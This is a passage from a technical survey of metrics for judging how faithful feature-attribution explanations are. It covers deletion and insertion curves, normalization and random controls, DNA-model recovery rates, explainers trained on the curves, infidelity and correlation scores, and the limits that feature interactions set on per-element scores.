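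An insertion curve begins with an empty input and restores the elements in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion. A smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve therefore count as better, and many studies report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

Let yₖ be the output after k of the d steps. By the trapezoid rule, the area is

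A = (1/d) × [ (y₀ + y_d)/2 + y₁ + y₂ + … + y_{d−1} ]

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average of y₁ to y_d instead. This makes the deletion area 0.025 smaller on the toy models, but the difference is negligible for an image with 50,176 pixels. Running a model 50,176 times per image is too slow, so evaluators change many pixels per step or sample points on the curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) proves a bound on the sampling error. With 200 random points and outputs between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate differs from the true area by more than 0.1 is at most about 4 percent.

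Studies of text models usually report AOPC, which ERASER averages over six cuts. Over the full ranking it is

AOPC = [1/(d + 1)] × [ (y₀ − y₀) + (y₀ − y₁) + … + (y₀ − y_d) ]

AOPC is then nearly y₀ minus the deletion area. For the correct ranking of the additive model, AOPC is 0.595 and 1 minus the deletion area is 0.60.

Other papers, such as *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* by Duan, Li and colleagues, name the curves by the order of removal. "Most relevant first" is the deletion curve. "Least relevant first" removes the lowest-ranked elements first, so a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible. After d − k removals, only the top k elements remain, just as after k steps of insertion. If both curves use the same replacement value, the least-relevant-first curve is therefore the insertion curve read backwards and has the same area.

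Møller and colleagues use this fact to argue that optimizing the insertion area also optimizes the deletion area. But their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked elements first, so the argument does not carry over to the usual deletion curve.

### Areas on the toy models

The next table gives the areas for the correct ranking and the average areas for random rankings. The random average is the same for both curves because adding and removing elements in random order both produce random subsets of every size.

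| Model | Deletion, correct | Insertion, correct | Random, either curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Additive | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Redundant | 0.475 | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| Joint | 0.025 | 0.775 | 0.15 |

In the redundant model, removing elements in the correct order keeps the output at 1 for nine removals and drops it to 0 at the tenth, which gives a deletion area of 9.5/20. In a random order, the output stays at 1 until the last of the ten copies is removed, at step 19.1 on average. In the joint model, the output drops when the first of the five elements is removed, which happens at step 1 with the correct ranking and at step 3.5 on average with a random one.

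Deletion reveals ranking errors when evidence is redundant, and insertion reveals them when evidence is joint. For example, a ranking might put one relevant element first and all the other relevant ones last. On the redundant model, this ranking gets the best possible insertion area (0.975) but the worst possible deletion area (also 0.975). On the joint model, it gets the best possible deletion area (0.025) but the worst possible insertion area (also 0.025). Half of all random rankings get the best insertion area on the redundant model because they start with a copy, and a quarter get the best deletion area on the joint model.

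On the additive model, the scores of the correct ranking and the random control differ by at most 0.10 on either curve. This gap is still detectable if the measurements have little noise, because random rankings of this model all score about the same. Their standard deviation is 0.027, so the correct ranking is 3.8 standard deviations from their mean. On the concentrated model the gap is 0.375, but this is only 1.6 standard deviations because random scores vary more, with one random ranking in 20 putting the dominant element first.

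The additive gap also grows when most of the input is irrelevant. With 80 inert elements appended, the correct ranking has a deletion area of 0.08, while the random control stays at 0.50. But scrambling the 20 relevant elements among themselves raises the area only to 0.10. The curve then mainly tests whether an attribution separates relevant elements from inert ones, and hardly tests how it orders the relevant ones.

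Sometimes no ranking is best for both curves. Suppose a model outputs 1 if elements B and C are both present, 0.4 if A is present without that pair, and 0 otherwise. The order B, C, A has the largest insertion area, 0.50. The order B, A, C has the smallest deletion area but also the smallest insertion area, both 0.30. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area contains the best set of every size if these best sets are nested, meaning that each contains the next smaller one. The best sets in this example are not nested, because the best single element is A and the best pair is B and C. They acknowledge that the nesting condition is unrealistic for many models.

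Real evaluations also rank attribution methods differently depending on the order of removal. Duan and colleagues ranked eight methods on convolutional image classifiers, once removing the most relevant elements first and once removing the least relevant first. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. Redundant and joint evidence would produce such disagreement, but so would the unnatural images that removal creates, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

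Some scores combine both orders but give more weight to early steps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use the Decaying Degradation Score, which is

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × [(n − i + 1)/n]³

Here Lᵢ is 1 if the model still predicts the original class after i of n steps of removing the least relevant elements first, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way for removing the most relevant elements first. With the 20 steps used for pixel maps, two-thirds of the weight falls on the first five. If the toy models predict the class whenever their score exceeds one half, the correct ranking gets 5.51 on the concentrated model and 5.48 on the joint one, but only 0.87 on the additive model and 0.54 on the redundant one. So the weighting brings back much of the problem with small values of k.

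### Why raw areas are not comparable

The area depends on the model as well as on the ranking. In the earlier log-odds example, 20 equal elements raise the log-odds from −5 to 5, and every ranking has a deletion area of 0.50. If the constant is −6 instead, every ranking has an area of 0.40. The model's confidence in the full input falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, but the area changes by as much as it does between a random and a correct ranking of the additive model.

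*Normalized AOPC* corrects for such differences by rescaling between the worst and best achievable scores:

normalized score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The next table applies this to the deletion areas and compares it with subtracting the correct ranking's area from the random control's. In all four models, the correct ranking is also the best one.

| Model | Best | Random | Worst | Random minus best | Random, normalized |
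|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Additive | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Redundant | 0.475 | 0.93 | 0.975 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Joint | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.775 | 0.125 | 0.83 |

By raw area, the joint model appears to have the best attribution and the redundant model the worst. Subtracting each area from that of the random control puts the redundant model first and the additive one last. Neither order reflects attribution quality, since all four rankings are correct. Normalizing correctly gives all four a score of 1, but a random ranking then scores anywhere from 0.09 to 0.83, depending on the model. A normalized score of 0.8 is therefore excellent on the redundant model but slightly below chance on the joint one.

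One can normalize a score by dividing its difference from the random control by the best ranking's difference from the random control. A random ranking then scores 0 on average, and the best ranking scores 1. The insertion area minus the deletion area already averages 0 for random rankings if both curves use the same replacement value, but its maximum still varies, from 0.20 on the additive model to 0.75 on the concentrated one.

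These corrections matter even when comparing two methods on the same model, because studies average over inputs. Suppose half the inputs behave like the concentrated model and half like the additive one. A method that is right on the concentrated inputs and random on the additive ones has an average deletion area of 0.31. A method that is right on the additive inputs and random on the concentrated ones has an average of 0.45. After normalization, both average 0.75. Averaging raw areas therefore favors methods that do well where the evidence is concentrated.

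Finding the best ranking takes many model runs. Twenty elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, but the output depends only on which elements are missing, so running the model on all 1,048,576 subsets is enough. Each further element doubles that number. For an image with 196 patches, a beam search that keeps five partial orderings needs roughly 96,500 runs to search for the best ranking and as many again for the worst. Computing the curve for a single ranking takes 197. *Normalized AOPC* gives this amount of computation as a reason to look for faster metrics. A random control needs only one more curve per random ranking, so there is little reason to leave it out.

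### Chance levels in DNA models

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) measures chance levels for models that predict whether a given transcription factor binds within a 512-base window of DNA. A transcription factor is a protein that regulates genes by binding to DNA at a short pattern of bases, called a motif. To score an attribution, evaluators often take the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution and report the recovery rate, which is the share of the annotated motif that this stretch covers.

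For a motif of length L in a window of length N, Han and Kim give the recovery rate expected by chance as L/(N − L + 1). This chance rate ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 factors because motifs differ in length. Motifs also tend to lie near the middle of the window, which raises the rate an attribution can reach without using the sequence. Accounting for this raises the chance rate for the factor CTCF from 0.039 to 0.070. Han and Kim then adjust each recovery rate s for its chance rate π by computing (s − π)/(1 − π).

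| Factor | Recovery rate | Chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

An earlier study classed CTCF and MAX as successes, GATA1 as a partial failure and the other two as complete failures. Han and Kim argue that correcting for chance overturns this classification, but GATA1 already ranks above MAX in the table's uncorrected rates, so the change comes mainly from measuring new models. The change is also less certain than it appears in the table, because GATA1's corrected rate ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs and overlapped with MAX's. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and is inconsistent about whether the corrected values come from its own models or from a published plot.

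The comparison also depends on how the rates are corrected for chance. Han and Kim also divided the earlier study's rates by chance, which made CTCF and MAX nearly equal, at 15.3 and 15.4 times the chance level. For the same rates, the adjusted score would be about 0.57 for CTCF and 0.29 for MAX.

The correction is most useful for TBP and SP1, whose recovery rates are no better than chance. The attributions for these two factors may still be correct. For both, a simple classifier that only counts short subsequences comes within 0.10 of the full model's AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. The TBP model also gives random sequences a higher average score than real binding sites (0.983 against 0.745). Both results suggest that the evidence is spread over the whole window. If so, a faithful attribution would not single out the motif.

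Han and Kim found two further problems with deletion curves. The first is that masking can add evidence. For CTCF, the output starts at 0.676, falls to 0.555 with 32 bases masked, rises to 0.767 with 128 masked and ends at 0.596 with all of them masked, so the model still predicts binding when no sequence is left. At the first step, masking random bases lowers the output to 0.401, which is lower than masking the top-ranked bases gives. For MAX, however, the output on the fully masked input is 0.032, and masking in the correct order lowers the output clearly more than masking in random order. Han and Kim recommend reporting the output on the fully masked input before showing any curve, which takes a single run of the model.

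The second problem is that masking can change the number of tokens. One of the two models, DNABERT-2, groups several bases into each token, and a masked base breaks up the token that contains it. The other, HyenaDNA, reads one base at a time.

| Bases masked | DNABERT-2 tokens | HyenaDNA tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 | 513 |
| 20 | 142.3 | 513 |
| 50 | 186.2 | 513 |
| 100 | 253.1 | 513 |
| 300 | 445.9 | 513 |
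| 512 | 514 | 513 |

DNABERT-2's curve therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and a change in how the rest of the sequence is split into tokens, so its area is not comparable with HyenaDNA's. A random control doesn't fully cancel this effect. The counts in the table are for scattered masks; if a ranking masked 100 neighboring bases instead, most of the other tokens would stay whole and the total would be only about 190. Han and Kim point to a better design by Kurth and colleagues, who remove whole tokens from DNABERT-2 and the same number of bases from the model they compare it with.

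### Scoring the sizes as well as the order

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order of the elements. In the concentrated model, an attribution that gives the dominant element 10 percent of the total and divides the rest equally among the others has the same areas as one that correctly gives the dominant element 80 percent.

Walker and colleagues introduced magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) in 2024, which addresses this. At each step of an insertion curve, MAS compares the model's output with the restored elements' share of the total attribution. For deletion, it uses the remaining elements' share. A mismatch lowers the insertion score and raises the deletion score. If the penalty is the absolute gap between the output and attribution curves, it lowers the insertion score by 0.35 for the attribution with 10 percent and by nothing for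 the correct one.

The comparison assumes that contributions add up, so MAS penalizes correct attributions when elements interact. In the redundant model, the first restored copy raises the output to 1, but Shapley values give it only a tenth of the attribution. MAS therefore subtracts 0.225 from the Shapley values' insertion score, but nothing from the score of an attribution that gives everything to one copy. The deletion version penalizes that one-copy attribution heavily, but it also penalizes the Shapley values by 0.225. In the joint model, the Shapley values lose 0.10 on each of the insertion and deletion curves.

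Implementations can also hide warning signs. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces the deletion curve with its running minimum before computing the score. For a curve like CTCF's, this would erase the rise in output that shows the masking has gone wrong.

### Attributions trained on the curves

If a good attribution is one with a small deletion area and a large insertion area, one can train a network to produce such attributions. But small changes in the scores don't change the areas until two elements swap places in the ranking, so there is no gradient to train on.

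Schinagl and colleagues solve this with a soft ranking, in which a region of the image can be partly inside the top k. Their method, AHA, trains an explainer network to minimize the deletion area and maximize the insertion area, weighting the two equally. During training, the explainer ranks square regions instead of single pixels, partly because an explainer that controlled every pixel could exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The trained explainer can also be fine-tuned for a few steps on the image being explained.

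Møller and colleagues train only on insertion. For each image, their method, Ra-NEM, draws random values of k, keeps the top k pixels and rewards the explainer if the classifier still makes its original prediction. Ra-NEM's explainer takes the classifier's internal activations as input, whereas AHA's processes the image and the class label through a separate vision network.

AHA and Ra-NEM outscore competing methods in some tests but not all. On ImageNet photographs and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AHA's insertion area minus its deletion area is 0.473. The best competing method, TIS, which estimates importance by removing groups of patches, gets 0.496 but takes about 70 times as long. With three refinement steps, AHA reaches 0.527 and is still twice as fast as TIS. Ra-NEM had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score on three of four classifiers and came fifth on the other, VGG16, with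 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. On two of the three classifiers where it came first, its lead over the runner-up did not reach the significance level that Møller and colleagues set.

When a method trains on a score, a good result on that score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the explainer may have learned how the classifier reacts to blanked regions instead of what it uses in intact images. Schinagl and colleagues therefore also tested AHA on MAS and on ROAD, which fills removed regions with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. The results below are for ViT-B/16 on 5,000 images, and higher values are better. AHA is used here without refinement. Unlike TIS and ViT-CX, both AHA and MDA optimize the curves, and MDA does so by searching for the best ranking separately for each image.

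| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA still comes first on ROAD, so its advantage is not purely an artifact of training. But its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA falls behind TIS. Part of these methods' gain on the curves evidently depends on how the evaluation fills in the missing elements. The MAS results are less independent because MAS starts from the same curves.

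Another experiment tests whether the maps are specific to the model they explain. Schinagl and colleagues took an AHA explainer trained for a related classifier, ViT-B/32, and scored its maps on ViT-B/16. The maps scored 0.650, compared with 0.715 for maps from AHA's own ViT-B/16 explainer and 0.624 for MDA maps made for ViT-B/16. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may use much the same evidence, but an explainer that had only learned to find the main object would give the same result.

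They also retrained a classifier on images in which a white circle marked every pair of sunglasses. The existing explainer kept highlighting ordinary features of sunglasses and highlighted the circle only after refinement on the new classifier. Unrefined maps therefore describe the classifier that the explainer was trained on, so someone auditing an updated model would need to retrain the explainer or refine each map.

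As a different check, Møller and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights. Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between old and new. But the explainer takes the classifier's activations as input, so a network trained purely to outline objects from those activations would also break down. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Ra-NEM has learned to do more than outline objects.

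Dembinsky and colleagues studied the same risk with a different target, training classifiers so that their attributions would fall on the foreground object. The images also contained a misleading cue, such as a colored square, that often gave away the class. The share of attribution on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the cue randomized rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images showing only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They interpret this through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. Because they optimized plausibility, the result supports the concern about deletion and insertion curves only by analogy.

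Training on the curves can also distort attributions of distributed evidence. Schinagl and colleagues argue that their objective favors compact maps because the output changes steeply only when the few regions that matter are removed. In the additive model, no ranking produces a steep change. Their soft ranking also favors clearly separated scores, so ten elements that contribute equally would tend to receive ten different values. Ra-NEM's objective uses only insertion, so when evidence is redundant, a ranking that starts with one copy already has the best possible insertion area. Training would not push the other nine copies above elements that the model ignores.

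## Testing whether attributions predict the effect of removing groups

Deletion and insertion curves test only the few groups of elements that the ranking selects, and most versions ignore the sizes of the scores. Other tests remove groups chosen independently of the attribution, usually at random, and compare the observed effect of each removal with the predicted effect, which is the sum of the removed elements' scores.

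### Four scores for the same comparison

Let S be a set of removed elements. Write φ(S) for the sum of their scores and Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x without S) for the observed fall in the output. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the mean squared gap between the two:

infidelity = E_S [ (φ(S) − Δ(S))² ]

Lower values are better. The original definition also allows perturbations other than removal, such as adding small amounts of noise. Scores must then measure the effect per unit of change, so an evaluator must first divide a contribution, such as an integrated gradient, by the element's distance from its reference value. In the toy models that distance is 1, so the division has no effect.

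Faithfulness correlation, proposed by Bhatt, Weller and Moura in 2020, fixes the number n of removed elements and replaces the gap with a correlation:

faithfulness correlation = corr( φ(S), Δ(S) ) over random S with |S| = n

Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a requirement:

φ(S) = Δ(S) for every S with |S| = n

Sensitivity-n requires that, for every group S of n elements, the sum of their attribution scores, φ(S), equals the change in the model's output when the group is removed, Δ(S). At n = 1, this means each score must equal its element's leave-one-out value. At n = d, where S contains all the elements, the requirement is completeness. An attribution can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the elements' contributions are additive, because n = 1 fixes each score and the larger sizes require each group's effect to equal the sum of its members' individual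 effects. Few attributions of real models meet the requirement exactly, so studies report the correlation between φ(S) and Δ(S) at a range of group sizes. This amounts to computing the faithfulness correlation at each size.

The linear datamodeling score compares ranks. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to test predictions of how a model's output depends on its training examples, and researchers later applied it to parts of a language model's input. If T is the set of elements that remain, then

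linear datamodeling score = rank correlation( φ(T), f(T alone) ) over random T

A common choice is to keep each element with probability one half, so that the size of T varies.

### What they measure on the toy models

The next table gives infidelity and faithfulness correlation for the Shapley values of the four toy models, with two or ten random elements removed.

| Model | Infidelity, 2 removed | Infidelity, 10 removed | Correlation, 2 removed | Correlation, 10 removed |
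|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0.015 | 0.26 | undefined | 0.01 |
| Joint | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The additive and concentrated models both get perfect scores. This is the main advantage of random removal over comprehensiveness, which is much lower for the additive model. Random removal also tests every element equally often, not only those at the top of the ranking.

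The infidelity of wrong attributions depends on the model. When the correct scores are shuffled among the elements, the average infidelity with two elements removed is 0.11 in the concentrated model and 0.0015 in the additive one. An infidelity of 0.001 would be excellent in the concentrated model but barely better than chance in the additive one, so infidelity needs a random control as much as the other scores do. Faithfulness correlation has a built-in control because its average for shuffled scores is 0 in both models.

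Faithfulness correlation fails when all contributions are equal. Suppose each of 20 elements contributes 0.05. Removing any pair then has a predicted and an observed effect of 0.10, so the correlation is undefined because neither quantity varies. On a real model the effects would differ slightly, and the correlation would mostly measure those small differences. Infidelity still works in this case, giving 0 for the correct scores and 0.01 for scores twice as large. Correlation can't detect this scaling error, or a constant added to every score, on any model.

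If the group size varies, as it does in the linear datamodeling score, the correlation is defined again, because larger groups have larger predicted and observed effects. But varying the size also raises the chance level. The table below uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation so that the values can be calculated exactly. Each element is kept with probability one half, and the random control shuffles the correct scores among the elements.

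| Model | Correct attribution | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1 | 0.08 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.86 |
| Redundant | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Joint | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the additive model, the output depends mostly on how many elements remain, and any fairly even set of positive scores tracks that number. Shuffled scores therefore reach a correlation of 0.86, so a correlation of 0.86 is not strong evidence of faithfulness. In the joint model, no attribution can reach a correlation above 0.40. Fixing the group size removes the effect of the number remaining but makes the correlation undefined again, so it is simpler to report a random control.

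### Interactions and the choice of group size

None of these tests works well when evidence is redundant. Removing fewer than ten elements never changes the redundant model's output, so an attribution that gives every element 0 gets a perfect infidelity score, while the Shapley values score worse because they predict effects that don't occur. Removing each element with probability one half hardly helps, because all ten copies are removed in only one case out of 1,024. Infidelity is then 0.001 for the all-zero attribution and 0.27 for the Shapley values.

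Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, give the formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. If ε is a random perturbation, it is

φ* = [ E(εεᵀ) ]⁻¹ E( ε [f(x) − f(x − ε)] )

provided the first matrix has an inverse. For the redundant model with half the elements removed on average, the formula gives each copy only about 0.001, so the best attribution by this test loses nearly all the credit, as LIME's did.

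For joint evidence, which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on the group size. With two elements removed, infidelity is 0.05 for leave-one-out values and 0.27 for Shapley values, because two random elements rarely include two of the five that matter. With ten removed, leave-one-out values predict an average fall of 2.5, although the output can fall by at most 1. Their infidelity rises to 3.2, while that of the Shapley values stays at 0.27. Both attributions have the same correlation at every group size, because the leave-one-out values are five times the Shapley values.

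One can also choose the sizes so that a particular method comes out best. The Shapley kernel gives a group D out of d elements a weight proportional to

1 / [ C(d, |D|) × |D| × (d − |D|) ]

where C(d, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups then count the most. Among attributions that satisfy completeness, Shapley values have the lowest infidelity under these weights. This is a useful way to compute them, but a benchmark that used the same weights would favor Shapley-based methods by construction. It is better to report results for several group sizes separately, including sizes large enough to remove all copies of a fact.

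### Soundness and completeness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, split the errors of an attribution into two kinds. It can give credit to elements that the model doesn't use, and it can miss elements that the model does use. Let A be the elements with positive scores and I the elements that carry predictive information. Then

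soundness = total score of the elements in both A and I / total score of A

completeness = total predictive information of the elements in both A and I / total predictive information of I

Separating soundness from completeness is useful when evidence is distributed, because an attribution that highlights only one of ten copies of the evidence could be fully sound but incomplete. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether the scores add up to the output.

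Because I is unknown, Li and colleagues estimate soundness by adding elements across a dataset in descending order of score until the model reaches a chosen accuracy. If a step raises accuracy by less than a set threshold, they count the elements it added as unpredictive. This works for additive evidence if the steps are large enough. In the joint model, if elements were added one at a time, the method would count the first four relevant elements as unpredictive and credit only the fifth, so a correct attribution would have a soundness of 0.2. In the redundant model, the first copy restores full performance, so the procedure stops before reaching the others.

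The method also assumes that if a model performs better on one set of elements than on another, the better set contains more predictive information in total. Interactions between elements can violate this assumption. Suppose a model needs either elements 1 and 2 or elements 3 and 4. It does better with 1 and 2 than with 1 and 3, which under the assumption implies that element 2 carries more information than element 3. But it also does better with 3 and 4 than with 2 and 4, which implies the opposite. Li and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for fully trained models, but training does not prevent a model from using such a rule.

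### One output and three preferred explanations

Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanation of the same output. It has four features, all present in the input. These are the outputs that the comparison uses:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
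| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |

The output is 0 when one feature or none is present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity uses these four single removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scored features.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
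|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation 12, 3, 2, 1 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 without the others. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only those two, so it lowers the output the most and gives the third explanation the best comprehensiveness.

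Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't erratic. The disagreement comes from interactions between features, since in an additive model the correct scores would have the best value on all three tests. Here the single-removal effects sum to 18, close to the total of 20, so the additivity test described earlier would make the contributions look nearly additive. The interactions become visible only when each feature is added alone, which gives effects that sum to 0.

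The ranking of explanations by infidelity can depend on whether features are removed singly or in pairs. Removing the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 1) instead of single features gives the three explanations infidelities of 89, 113 and 107. The third explanation now ranks ahead of the second instead of behind it.

Shanklin and colleagues explain such reversals by dividing each metric into three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), which response to each altered input counts in the explanation's favor (the assessment), and how to combine the assessments into one number (the aggregation).

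| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and observed effect | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of one size | Predicted and observed effect, as a pair | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the selected elements | Fall in the output | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | Selected elements alone | Output retained | Mean of one value |
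| Insertion area | Growing sets of top-ranked elements | Output reached | Mean |

The linear datamodeling score differs from the faithfulness correlation in that its comparisons vary in size and it aggregates them using ranks.

They argue that the metrics disagree because faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, not because some metrics measure it badly. Faithfulness means accuracy, and one can only check the accuracy of a definite statement. But people can read a list of scores as a prediction of what each removal does, as a ranking, or as a selection of the most important elements. A metric has to use one of these readings, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which.

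They justify the choice by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. They apply this to the adverse action notices discussed earlier. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with an approved applicant. An example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and a reference near that threshold also suits a notice meant to help people qualify. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every factor.

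The same considerations don't settle how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximizing a version of the faithfulness correlation under the Shapley kernel. A lender that chooses factors this way has therefore implicitly chosen a metric, and would still need to defend how it divides joint effects.

The framework is more useful for ruling out metrics than for finding a single best one. For instance, if doctors will judge a heatmap by the total score in a region, infidelity on region-sized groups tests the reading they rely on, but comprehensiveness at k = 2 doesn't. The framework gives no way to choose between two equally reasonable readings.

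### What one score per element cannot predict

With some interactions, no list of scores can predict all removals correctly. Take a model that outputs 1 only if two elements are both present. Removing either element, or both, lowers the output by 1. The total error of the scores φ₁ and φ₂ over these removals is

|1 − φ₁| + |1 − φ₂| + |1 − φ₁ − φ₂| ≥ |(1 − φ₁) + (1 − φ₂) − (1 − φ₁ − φ₂)| = 1

The total error is therefore at least 1, whatever the scores. The Shapley values (1/2 and 1/2), the leave-one-out values (1 and 1) and an attribution that gives everything to one element all give a total of 1, so this measure can't distinguish them. The total squared error, as in infidelity, is lowest at 2/3 and 2/3, which matches none of the three.

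In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study this limit for larger inputs. Their total deletion error adds up |Δ(S) − φ(S)| over every set S. Their total insertion error does the same for sets added to an empty input. They state their main theorem for a model whose d input elements form three equal-sized sets A, B and C. The model's output starts at 0, increases by 1 if every element of A and B is present, and increases by another 1 if every element of B and C is present. This function is called a binomial because it is a sum of two products.

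Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, meaning that it minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original problem. The theorem states that the total insertion error of the binomial is at least such a bound. It doesn't give a formula for the bound in terms of d, and some valid dual solutions give a bound of only 0. You and colleagues therefore computed the best bounds numerically for inputs of up to 20 elements and fitted the curve

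4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d)

The paper conjectures from this fit that the error keeps growing exponentially. It makes a similar conjecture about the total deletion error of a single product of all d elements, with a fitted exponent of 0.665d.

For the single product, we can prove how the smallest total deletion error grows with the number of elements, d. Giving every element the average score never raises the total error, so equal scores can achieve the minimum. For even d, the best equal score is 2/d, which gives a total error of C(d, d/2) − 1. This is 1 for two elements, as above, and 184,755 for 20, close to the fitted curve's value of about 185,000.

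But these totals cover 2^d sets, and 2^d is e^(0.693d), which grows faster than either fitted curve. Averaged over all 1,048,576 sets, the deletion error for 20 elements is 0.18 per set, compared with 0.25 for two elements. For the binomial, giving every element a score of 0 produces a total insertion error of 2 × 2^(d/3), because few sets contain all of A and B or all of B and C. The smallest possible error per set therefore shrinks toward 0 as d grows. With 18 elements, the all-zero scores have a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets. The fitted curve is only a rough guide, since it gives a higher total of about 139 for 18 elements.

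The all-zero scores miss everything the model uses, so their small average error is no reason to trust them. Averaging the error over all sets can hide the limit, just as random removals hid the redundant copies, but the limit still applies to the sets where the interaction takes effect.

The limit arises because the model multiplies elements together. You et al. attribute it to correlated features, but the theorem concerns a single input and doesn't involve statistical correlation. If contributions are additive, the correct scores have zero error on every set, however many elements the input has. Spread-out evidence is therefore not in itself a problem for explanations that give each element one score.

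### Scoring groups of elements

To fix this, You and colleagues propose scoring groups as well as single elements. A group contributes its score only when all its members are present. In the two-element example, a single group with a score of 1 predicts the effect of every removal exactly. More generally, they prove that if a model's output is a polynomial with m terms, counting terms that use the same elements as one, then m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error.

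For the joint model, one group of five elements is enough. Redundant evidence needs many more groups. With two copies, the output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which takes three groups with scores of 1, 1 and −1. With ten copies, the rule is still simple to state (any one copy is enough), but predicting every case requires 1,023 groups, about half of them with negative scores.

Their method, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns a small number of groups for each input:

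1. A trained attention module produces up to 20 groups, each containing the highest-scored 20 percent of the elements. Groups can overlap.
2. The original model, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each group alone.
3. A second trained module gives each group a weight, setting many weights to exactly 0.
4. The final prediction is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions.

Training uses only the task's labels, not annotations of the correct groups. You et al. tested the approach on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and questions about short texts (MultiRC). They compared it with models that see only the 20 percent of elements that an existing attribution method ranks highest.

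| Model | ImageNet-S, error rate | CosmoGrid, mean squared error | MultiRC, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| Top 20% by RISE | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.366 |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error on the two image tasks and ties with RISE on MultiRC. The comparison favors it somewhat, because its groups together can cover much more than 20 percent of the input, while each competitor gets only one group. Using several groups seems to matter, since the error on ImageNet-S was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five. Using more than five brought little further improvement.

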